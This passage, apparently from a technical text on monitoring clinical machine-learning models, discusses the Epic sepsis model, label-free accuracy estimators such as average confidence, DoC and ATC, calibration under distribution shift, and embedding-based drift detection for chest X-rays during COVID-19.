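With the earliest cut-off, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the rate among all patients in the study, so an alert at that stage gave a doctor almost no information.

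Part of the drop came from the shortage of data early in a stay. To estimate how much, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop, from 0.62 to 0.47, suggests it depended more on clinicians' behaviour.

That dependence adds a third possible reason for the extra alerts in 2020. If doctors gave antibiotics to more feverish patients while they waited for COVID-19 test results, those prescriptions could have raised the model's scores. A monitoring team would then have been measuring a change in how doctors prescribed.

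The pause is also easier to defend because the model rarely gave doctors new information. Nurses were facing a number of alerts that, Singh said, "felt untenable", and the hospital lost very little by turning them off, whether or not the model had deteriorated. If the model had been catching cases that doctors missed, pausing it in response to the same signal could have led to deaths.

### The version released in 2022

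Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the hospital had decommissioned the model, but the Michigan hospital later put the original version back into use. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, it triggered alerts there until late 2024, when the hospital switched to a second version that Epic had released in 2022. The second version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

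Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before the doctors' first relevant order, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to have largely overcome the weakness that Kamran and colleagues found. The researchers warned that the model's alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Since those orders help define who had sepsis, this could have inflated the results.

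False alerts are still common. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital's scores and alert share are a poor reference for another's.

The new version's high AUROC also depends on how researchers count predictions. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but a nurse sees one score at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.86 with one score per patient and 0.62 when every prediction counted separately.

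## Confidence shift: estimating accuracy from a model's own scores

The alert share at the Michigan hospital depended only on whether each patient's score reached 6. If every score of 1 had risen to 5, the share would have stayed the same. The full set of scores contains more information, enough to estimate the model's current accuracy without knowing any outcomes if the model is calibrated.

### Measuring the shift

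Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia example installs a new classifier with a wider range of scores. Its confidence scores on five films are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The simplest summary is the mean, 3.95 / 5 = 0.79. If the mean was 0.90 in the reference window, mean confidence has fallen by 11 percentage points.

*Entropy*, −Σ p ln p summed over the possible answers, measures how widely a model spreads its probability among them. It is zero when one answer gets all the probability and highest when all answers get the same. With two answers, entropy ranks cases by confidence in the same order as the top probability does. With three, the two measures can disagree. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95, although the top probability is 0.6 both times.

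Mean confidence can stay the same even when the distribution changes a lot. If every answer used to have confidence 0.79, and now half have 0.99 and half 0.59, the mean is still 0.79. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. For each confidence level, it calculates the share of cases at or below that level in the recent window and in the reference window. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. If 35% of recent cases but only 20% of reference cases have confidence of 0.8 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other level, D is 0.15. With n recent and m reference cases, the usual threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). That is 0.06 with 1,000 cases in each window and 0.19 with 100, so a D of 0.15 raises an alarm only with the larger windows.

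### From confidence to accuracy

If the model is calibrated, the five confidences add up to the expected number of correct answers, 3.95, so the expected accuracy is 0.79. This estimator is called *average confidence*. Kivimäki and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the model is calibrated on the recent cases, the estimator is right on average and approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows.

They also showed how to calculate the uncertainty by treating each answer as a separate coin toss with its own probability p of being correct. Each answer then adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct answers. For the five answers, the variances add up to 0.75, which gives a standard deviation of 0.86 correct answers, or 17 points of accuracy. For 500 answers in the same proportions, the standard deviation is 1.7 points, and the 95% range runs from about 76% to 82%. This range accounts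 for chance but not for the possibility that the model is no longer calibrated.

Accuracy treats a missed pneumonia and a needless alert as equally bad. *Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE), available in the open-source monitoring library NannyML, estimates the two errors separately. Suppose the model flags three films as pneumonia with confidence 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and clears two others with confidence 0.9 and 0.7. By those scores, the two cleared patients have pneumonia with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3.

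| | Expected with pneumonia | Expected without |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (3 films) | 0.95 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.35 | 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.65 |
| Cleared (2 films) | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 |

This is an expected *confusion matrix*, a table of the expected number of right and wrong answers of each kind. Expected precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 2.35 / 3, or 78%. Expected *recall*, the share of ill patients whom the model flags, is roughly 2.35 / 2.75, or 85%. The recall figure is approximate because the number of ill patients is uncertain. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) instead go through every possible combination of counts, which gives an expected recall of 88% in this example. The two estimates converge in large batches.

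None of these figures changes when the correct answers change. If the later diagnoses show that only the answer at 0.6 was wrong, accuracy was 80%, close to the estimate of 0.79. But if the infection that leaves films clear has reached the hospital and both cleared patients also have pneumonia, accuracy was only 40%. The films and scores are the same in both cases, so the estimate is still 0.79, and the table still shows 0.4 missed patients when there are two. No label-free method can detect this concept shift from inputs and outputs alone.

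### Correcting for a model that is not calibrated

Many models are overconfident even in the reference window. Suppose this one had a mean confidence of 90% there but an accuracy of 85%. Its mean confidence would then probably overstate its accuracy on new films too. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues proposed using the *difference of confidences* (DoC) instead. The simplest version subtracts the fall in mean confidence, here from 90% to 79%, from the reference accuracy, which gives 85 − (90 − 79) = 74%. This estimate is correct only if the model is still overconfident by five points.

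In the fuller version, Guillory and colleagues artificially corrupted labelled images, for example by blurring them, and fitted a line relating the loss of accuracy to the fall in confidence. If accuracy fell by 1.3 points for each point of confidence, an 11-point fall in confidence would predict a 14-point loss of accuracy, to about 71%. The operator has to assume that the line fitted to artificial corruption also holds for whatever has changed in the deployed model's data.

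The simple version of DoC does worse than average confidence only if the gap between confidence and accuracy falls below half its old size or changes sign. If the model was five points overconfident and is now four points overconfident, average confidence is wrong by four points and DoC by one. This example contradicts the 2024 claim by Kivimäki and colleagues that DoC must do worse whenever the gap shrinks.

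*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of recent cases whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The reference accuracy is 85%, so the operator chooses the threshold that 85% of reference cases exceed. If that threshold is 0.65, four of the five films exceed it and the estimate is 80%. ATC doesn't treat confidence as a probability. The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, but the estimate is accurate only if their number still matches the number of errors.

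Garg and colleagues proved that this holds in a simple artificial problem with two features. One always indicates the right answer, while the other usually agrees with it in the training data but may agree less often later. As the second feature becomes less reliable, a model that relies partly on it loses accuracy, and ATC's estimate falls by the same amount. If the range of the first feature also narrows, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

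### How large the errors are

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers on photographs and drawings that differed from their training data. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points. Estimating accuracy from average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, the simple version of DoC to 7.2, and the fitted version to 5.0. Replacing confidence with entropy in the fitted version raised the error to 7.5. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, even the fitted version was off by 39 points.

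Garg and colleagues compared the methods on a wider range of tasks after recalibrating each model on old data. The table gives average errors in percentage points and uses the simple version of DoC.

| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 images, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
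| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The last two rows used the same categories as training, but the images showed subtypes the model had never seen. An operator whose model receives new kinds of case can therefore expect much larger errors than the ImageNet result suggests.

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but it did worst overall in the 2024 experiments by Kivimäki and colleagues. They used simulated tabular data instead of images so that they could produce covariate shift without concept shift. Each case had two features and a yes-or-no outcome. In one scenario the outcome depended on which side of a straight line the case fell, and in the other on its distance from a circle. They trained seven kinds of model on 100,000 cases, 20% of them hard to predict, and recalibrated each model on another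 25,000. Then they raised the share of hard cases in steps to 60% and estimated accuracy in batches of 500, repeating each test 1,000 times.

The results below are for the largest shift, with recalibrated scores. LightGBM and random forest both combine many decision trees.

| Model and scenario | Accuracy before and after | Error of average confidence | Error of DoC | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
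| LightGBM, line | 91.7% to 88.6% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Random forest, line | 90.2% to 86.4% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| LightGBM, circle | 92.2% to 86.9% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Logistic regression, circle | 80.1% to 51.8% | 26.8 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

An error of 1.1 points is about the smallest possible for a batch of 500. Batch accuracy varies by chance, so even an estimate equal to the model's true accuracy would miss the batch figure by about 1.1 points on average. An accuracy loss of three points is therefore detectable over several batches. ATC's error for the same model was twice the loss it was supposed to measure.

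In the circle scenario, the accuracy of logistic regression fell to chance, while the estimate from average confidence was still about 79%. Logistic regression separates cases with a straight line, which can't follow a circle, so its scores probably contained very little information about which cases were hard.

Kivimäki and colleagues found that the error of average confidence correlated with the model's calibration error at 0.98 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other. They offer this as a possible reason why earlier studies, which did not report calibration errors, disagreed about the value of recalibrating. The correlation is partly expected, because the error of average confidence is the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, but it also suggests why the rankings conflict. Average confidence works best when the model stays calibrated under the shift, as LightGBM did, and ATC has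 the advantage when calibration fails in the way it does for image classifiers. The operator can't check which case applies without outcomes.

### Why recalibrating on old data does not cure overconfidence

Image classifiers tend to become more overconfident under distribution shift. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and other researchers showed in 2019 that calibration can deteriorate even when accuracy partly holds up. On ImageNet-A, where the classifiers were nearly always wrong, their average confidence was about 48 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

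The standard remedy is *temperature scaling*. A neural network produces a raw score for each answer and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the conversion. For example, if there are only two possible answers and their raw scores are three units apart, the higher-scoring answer gets a probability of 0.95. Setting T = 1.5 reduces the gap to two units and the probability to 0.88. The developer chooses the T that makes confidence match accuracy on old labelled cases.

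In experiments by Garg and colleagues, this reduced the error of average confidence on natural ImageNet shifts from 18.1 to 6.0 points. But the right T for the new cases may be 3 instead of 1.5, and finding that out would require new outcomes.

Confidence can misestimate accuracy even when the link between input and outcome is unchanged. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to two groups of patients, and is right on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. If the reference window contains equal numbers of each, the model is perfectly calibrated there, because 80% of its answers are correct. Now the second group grows to 90% of patients. Accuracy falls to 72% while confidence stays at 80%, and recalibrating on the reference window doesn't help because the model was already calibrated on it. The same problem affected logistic regression in the circle scenario. After recalibration, its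 calibration error was 0.1% before the shift, the lowest in the experiments, and 27% at the end.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) likewise reports that models calibrated on old data often give unreliable confidence under covariate shift. A better approach is to recalibrate for the new mix of inputs. In the example, importance weighting would make the second group count for 90% of the old labelled cases and bring the confidence down to the correct 72%. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, designed for covariate shift, that adapts the calibration to the shifted inputs for yes-or-no predictions on tabular data. If patients in the second group have also become harder to diagnose, weighting the old cases will not reveal it.

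### Rare diseases and changing prevalence

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested these estimators on real chest X-rays from three public collections, each with between 112,000 and 223,000 X-rays. They trained separate models on each collection to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then estimated each model's performance on X-rays from its own collection and from the other two.

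They also extended ATC and DoC to the full confusion matrix by treating flagged and cleared films separately. For ATC, they chose a threshold so that the share of flagged reference films above it matched the reference precision. They chose a second threshold for cleared films in the same way. The table gives average errors in percentage points on films from the other collections.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
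|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 |
| ATC, one threshold | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| ATC, separate thresholds | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| DoC, separate corrections | 3.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 |

Although accuracy could be estimated within three points, even the best method's estimate of precision was off by about 15 points. CBPE's error in precision was 47 points on films from the model's own collection, almost as large as on shifted films, so the shift wasn't the cause. Flühmann and colleagues attribute the error to poor calibration. A large error in precision can accompany a small error in accuracy because precision depends only on flagged films. If a model flags 5% of films with an average confidence of 80%, but only 33% of those patients are ill, precision is overestimated by 47 points and accuracy by just 2.4. Temperature scaling barely changed the calibration of these models. Using a separate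 temperature for each class improved calibration substantially but did not consistently improve the estimates.

In a further test, they added two white bars to the sides of some films. In the training data, the bars usually appeared with fluid around the lungs, so the model could learn to rely on them. They then varied the share of test films in which the bars correctly indicated fluid. As the bars became less reliable, the estimators tracked the drop in accuracy but still overestimated accuracy. When the bars were more reliable than in training, the estimators underestimated it, which could cause a false alarm in a monitoring system.

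All the methods performed poorly when the researchers changed how common the disease was, from 38% of films to anywhere between 5% and 95%. Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose a calibrated model gives a film an 80% probability of disease when 38% of patients have it. If only 5% of patients have the disease and the films of ill and healthy patients look the same as before, the same score now corresponds to a probability of 26%. This change, called label shift, makes the old probabilities wrong even though the model still separates ill from healthy patients as well as before.

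The simpler versions of ATC and DoC estimated recall well but precision badly. Unlike recall, precision depends on how common the disease is. The versions that estimate a confusion matrix were better at estimating precision and worse at estimating recall. An operator who doesn't know whether the disease has become more common can't tell which estimate to trust. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining performance estimates with methods that detect a shift and identify its type.

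Newer methods have reduced these errors but not removed them. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate each class separately, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They also average several measures of confidence. Their classification tests included a skin-lesion model that they trained on one collection and applied to seven from other institutions. The average error in estimated accuracy across all three classification tasks was 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best earlier method, but the error for precision was still 24 points. They chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, which may make the comparison somewhat too favourable to their approach.

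Li and colleagues call the idea that old calibration carries over to new data "an assumption, not a guarantee". They found the assumption reasonable when a scanner or imaging protocol changes but the link between image and diagnosis largely stays the same. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample of new cases. That seems right wherever an expert can label a case in minutes, but it doesn't help a lender who has to wait two years to see whether a loan defaults.

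The mix of predictions also affects accuracy estimates outside medicine. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with a method that uses the training data's label mix as a reference. The error of average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted labels, while most of the other method's errors stayed below 10 points. A fixed reference presumably helps only while the true mix stays close to the training mix.

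### When a fall in confidence is harmless

Suppose a software update makes X-rays slightly blurrier, and the pneumonia model's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on every film. No score crosses the 50% threshold, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. But an accuracy estimate based on average confidence falls by 15 points. The fall in confidence is harmless if doctors see only "flagged" or "cleared". If they use the probabilities to decide whom to treat first, calibration matters too, and the Brier score may have worsened.

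An estimator can also exaggerate a real loss of accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated scores that were calibrated by design and gradually lowered the true accuracy from 90% to 84%. Average confidence followed the decline, while ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy. An operator using ATC would have raised the alarm too early or mistaken a moderate loss for a severe one.

The effect of a fall in confidence also depends on what happens to uncertain cases. If the hospital sends every answer with confidence below 0.75 to a radiologist, the radiologist reads two of the five films in the example, and the expected accuracy on the other three is 88%. A further fall in confidence would then mean more work for the radiologist, but not necessarily more mistakes. This doesn't protect against confident mistakes, because those films never reach the radiologist.

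### A new mammography scanner

A shift in scores can also lead directly to wrong decisions. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a breast-cancer model on British mammograms. They set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where *sensitivity* (recall) equalled *specificity* (the share of healthy cases that the model clears). Then they applied the model to 4,152 screening cases from Hungarian clinics that used an IMS Giotto scanner.

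The model's AUROC held up, but its scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295, the same as for a model that caught 95% of cancers but cleared only 34.5% of healthy images. After the researchers corrected the scores, the index rose to 0.651, which is what a model would get if both rates were about 83%.

Their correction needs no diagnoses, because it only maps each new score to the reference score at the same percentile. For example, a score of 0.7 that is higher than 90% of recent scores from the new scanner becomes the score that was higher than 90% of the reference scores. The order of the images doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either, but the old threshold works again. As few as 250 cases from the new scanner were enough for good results, and many screening sites see 500 new cases within days. Biopsy results,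 by contrast, are not available when the model reads the image.

On Siemens and GE scanners, the correction left Youden's index about the same (0.60 before and 0.59 after for Siemens, 0.64 both times for GE), although the new scores had upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity there too. The shift had exchanged one kind of error for another, and whether that causes harm depends on how a screening programme weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

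The correction is safe only if cancer is about as common as before. Suppose the model flags 10% of images in the reference window, and later 15% because more of the women have cancer. Matching the ranks brings the share back to 10%, which clears a third of the images the model would have flagged, including some with cancer. The rise in scores needs correcting if a scanner caused it, but if disease caused it, more women need follow-up examinations. Michigan's staff faced this choice in 2020 when the sepsis alerts multiplied.

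Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that someone can investigate. They also suggest directly monitoring characteristics of the patients and images, including age, breast density and image quality. Kivimäki and colleagues also recommend monitoring the inputs, because a model's confidence can't be expected to be accurate for inputs unlike any in its training data.

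## Chest X-rays in Ontario: embedding drift when COVID-19 arrived

In March 2020, COVID-19 changed the chest X-rays hospitals were taking. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent within weeks, and fewer patients with other illnesses came to hospital. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether comparing embeddings would have revealed the change, using five years of X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario.

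### From an X-ray to an embedding

Comparing X-rays pixel by pixel doesn't work well, because a patient standing slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Kore and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a neural network whose encoder compresses an image into an embedding and whose decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, so the embedding keeps the information that helps most in rebuilding them. Their encoder reduced each image from 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 numbers, to 512 numbers.

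An autoencoder is trained without diagnostic labels, so a small shadow that distinguishes pneumonia from a healthy lung may barely affect the embedding, while a change of scanner may affect it a lot.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two windows of embeddings, Kore and colleagues used the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = ‖μ_recent − μ_ref‖²

where each μ is the average embedding in a window, taken after a function called a *kernel* has mapped the embeddings into a much larger space. Plain averages would miss too much. If half the reference embeddings are at 0 and half at 2, and all the recent ones are at 1, both windows average 1 although they have nothing in common.

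Nobody has to compute the mapped embeddings, because the distance depends only on the kernel's value k for pairs of images:

MMD² ≈ (average k within the recent window) + (average k within the reference window) − 2 × (average k between the windows)

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), with σ set to the median distance between embeddings. The kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, so MMD² is large when images resemble others in their own window more than they resemble images in the other window.

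Suppose each embedding is a single number and σ is 1. Two reference films have embeddings 0 and 1, and two recent films have 2 and 3. k is 0.37 for the pair of films within each window and averages 0.10 over the four pairs that cross windows, so MMD² is 0.37 + 0.37 − 2 × 0.10, or about 0.53.

A *permutation test* shows whether chance could produce a value that large:

1. Compute MMD² for the real windows.
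2. Pool all the images and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as an alarm. The four films in the example can be split into two pairs in only three ways, which give MMD² values of 0.53, −0.02 and −0.52 (the estimate can fall below zero by chance). The real split gives the largest value, so p is 1/3, the lowest possible with three splits. With equal numbers of films in the two windows, p can fall below 0.05 only if each window has at least four.

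### Testing the classifier's outputs instead

*Black-box shift detection* compares the classifier's outputs in the two windows instead of the images. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced it in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, with the example of a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in a week of January. They proved that under label shift, the mix of predictions changes if and only if the mix of true outcomes does, provided that the model can tell the outcomes apart. The invented hospital's first model flags far more of the patients with pneumonia than of the others, so the share it flags rises whenever pneumonia becomes more common. That share would stay the same only if the model flagged both groups at the same rate.

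Rabanser and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated shifts in small images of digits and everyday objects. Classifier outputs did best overall, but the result depended on the statistical test. With 1,000 recent images, testing each output separately with Kolmogorov–Smirnov detected 70% of shifts, while MMD on the same outputs detected 50%. With an untrained autoencoder, Kolmogorov–Smirnov detected 56% and MMD 61%. Kore and colleagues applied MMD to everything, including the outputs, so they may have understated how well output monitoring can detect shifts.

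### Four monitors at Trillium

The Trillium data held 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier for 14 findings on 10,000 scans from the first half of 2016. They took the true answers from a program that extracts findings from radiologists' reports. They compared four monitors: the AUROC averaged over the findings, MMD on the image embeddings, MMD on the 14 outputs, and MMD on embeddings and outputs joined into one list.

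The pandemic experiment compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from an earlier 30-day window, with 30 days between them, and moved both windows forward through time. The average AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave. The combined image-and-output test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and later the end of the first wave, both with a delay.

The design causes some delay because, ten days into an outbreak, only a third of a 30-day window falls within it. When patient numbers fell, the researchers also lengthened the windows until they held 500 images, which added older images.

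The end of the wave also raised an alarm because the reference window moves. By then the spring's X-rays had become the reference, so a return towards normal counted as a shift. An alarm from this design means that images differ from those of a month or two earlier, but not necessarily from the images on which the classifier was known to work. A slow change over several years might never raise an alarm.

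### Which changes the tests detected

Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the patients. Using 4,000 images in each window, they replaced part of the recent sample with patients from a single group and recorded how large the replacement had to be for the combined test to detect it. If the samples mirrored the hospital's patients, each group's share changed as follows.

| Group | Usual share of patients | Replacement needed | Resulting share |
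|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 73% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |

The researchers could not explain the differences, but the formula for MMD accounts for part of them. If a group already makes up a share s of patients, and a fraction a of the images is replaced with images from that group, the MMD between the windows is a × (1 − s) times the MMD between the group and everyone else. The factor (1 − s) is 0.94 for the youngest patients and 0.38 for the oldest, because most of the images replaced in the test with older patients already showed older patients. This factor alone would make the replacement needed for the over-65s about 2.5 times as large as for the youngest patients. It was actually six times as large, so young adults' X-rays probably also differ more from other patients' X-rays in the outputs of the encoder and classifier.

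*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) found a similar pattern in 130,486 retinal photographs, where shifts towards rarer ethnic groups were easier to detect. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because the tests at Trillium detected a rise in inpatients more easily than a rise in outpatients, even though outpatients were only 19% of patients.

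Sample size mattered even more. When the researchers replaced part of a window with male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 only when they replaced 40% of the window, which would raise the share of men from 50% to 70%.

Both results fit a rough rule. Chance produces values of MMD² in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of images, while a real shift contributes the square of its size. Detecting a shift half as large therefore takes four times as many images. Cutting the sample from 4,000 images to 500 would raise the smallest detectable replacement from 40% to 113% (40% × √8), which is impossible. The pandemic test raised an alarm with 500 images, so the change in spring 2020 was probably larger, by this measure, than replacing every patient with a man.

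### How long it takes to collect 4,000 images

Kore and colleagues warned that collecting 4,000 new X-rays takes days at a large provider and months at a small one, possibly too long for clinicians to intervene promptly. Trillium's data set averages 131 usable images a day, so collecting 4,000 takes about a month. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston would need about as long, since it took 90,581 chest X-ray studies in two years (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*). A provider taking about 1,000 X-rays a day would need four days. A clinic taking 20 a day would need 200 days, and by then patients from the first half of that period would have had their results for months.

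A better encoder can detect a change sooner. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested encoders trained by *self-supervision*, in which a network learns from images without diagnoses. On two public chest X-ray collections, these encoders detected an average of 85% of changes in the sex mix with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. One of the changes, from 44% women to 25%, was about the size of the 40% replacement that took 4,000 images to detect in Ontario. Trillium would collect 250 images in two days and 1,000 in about eight. An encoder trained only on everyday photographs also did well, so a hospital wouldn't necessarily have to train its own.

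The same experiments showed why a monitor needs both embeddings and outputs. Tests on the classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of male and female patients, because sex has little to do with whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. When the researchers changed how common the disease was, tests on the outputs worked best, and the embedding tests detected fewer than half of the shifts on average. With 1,000 images, tests that used both detected more than 80% of the shifts of nearly every kind. The researchers simulated all of these shifts by resampling, and the detection rates don't show whether any of them made a classifier less accurate.

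### Early warning or false alarm

The Trillium alarm was false if judged by average AUROC, which had not worsened. Hospitals track AUROC to learn whether a classifier still ranks patients correctly, and by that measure this one apparently did. Kore and colleagues instead present the flat AUROC as a weakness of performance monitoring, because it did not reflect an obvious change in the patients.

One reply from Kore and colleagues is that averages hide losses on single findings. If the AUROC for one of 14 findings falls by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.007. In a simulated shift towards one of Trillium's hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for some single findings changed more. This is a good reason to distrust the average, but a hospital with labels could track each finding separately. Kore and colleagues object that 14 noisy curves are tiring to watch.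 That's a fair objection, but an embedding alarm doesn't identify which finding the model now reads less accurately, so someone would have to look at the curves anyway.

The researchers also argue that labels taken from reports may drift. Radiologists might describe the same shadow differently once they suspect COVID-19, and the program that processes their reports could then assign different findings. The researchers did not test whether this happened at Trillium. Random labelling errors would normally pull AUROC down towards 0.5, so the errors would have to resemble the classifier's own mistakes to hide a real drop in performance. That is possible, but if the labels are that unreliable, the study can't establish whether the alarm was true or false.

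Their argument about hand-labelled samples is stronger. Suppose 8% of a model's answers are wrong for men and 20% for women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women because that was once its patient mix. The check gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses, the true rate becomes 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2%. A drift test would prompt the hospital to redraw its sample. The argument doesn't justify the Trillium alarm, since the researchers labelled those images automatically and did not depend on a fixed sample.

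AUROC can also stay level while scores shift relative to a fixed threshold, as they did on the Hungarian mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography model at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect patients' care. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on older mammograms. But with a threshold set on images from 2016, the model would have recalled 11 to 12% of women for further tests, compared with 4 to 5% for the first human reader. The researchers had to change the threshold after about two weeks. Trillium could have had a similar problem despite a flat AUROC. In London, the recall rate was enough to reveal the problem, and counting recalls is much simpler than comparing embeddings.

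COVID-19 was not among the classifier's 14 findings, so AUROC for those findings could not show how the classifier handled the new disease. Kore and colleagues mention the risk that a model will call an unfamiliar illness normal. The best argument for the alarm is that it would have given a hospital a reason to check for this error.

The alarm would not have been an early warning, since the researchers acknowledge that the changes were obvious to radiologists at the time. Radiologists also usually report on an X-ray within days, so labels for these findings can arrive before a 30-day window has filled. The embedding test might have given useful lead time for a model whose outcomes take months, but it had little chance of doing so here. The alarm is best described as a correct detection of new patients and an unproven warning about the classifier. Harmless shifts can also trigger embedding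 alarms, a problem that *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* studies directly.

Where labels are expensive, Kore and colleagues recommend using an alarm to decide when to collect them. Rabanser and colleagues had already proposed a way to need fewer labels. They trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from old ones, then checked the original model's accuracy on the images that looked most clearly new. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images.

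### The same months in Boston

Merkow and colleagues ran a similar test at Massachusetts General, but kept the reference window fixed at October to December 2019. Their drift score combines image embeddings, the classifier's outputs and metadata, such as the patient's age and the type of scanner. They used a general inequality to set the alarm threshold at 10 in advance, which was meant to keep false alarms below 1% of windows.

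The score started to climb in mid-March 2020. It was still below the threshold in 27 of the daily windows after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, which puts the alarm at about 6 April. Each window covered 30 days, so X-rays taken before the emergency caused much of the delay. The score then stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021. With a moving reference, it would have fallen as the reference came to include the newer X-rays.

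The Boston results support the argument that averages hide losses. For each finding, the researchers calculated how often AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference mean.

| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score 10 or above | Main change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% | Fell |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Rose |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% | Rose slightly |
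| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 85% | 81% | Moved both ways |

The classifier became much worse at recognising an enlarged heart and better at recognising lung opacity. An alarm here meant that performance had become unpredictable, and only labels could show which findings the classifier now recognised less well. The windows also provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples would, because nearly all the high scores come from a single event, the pandemic, and neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days.

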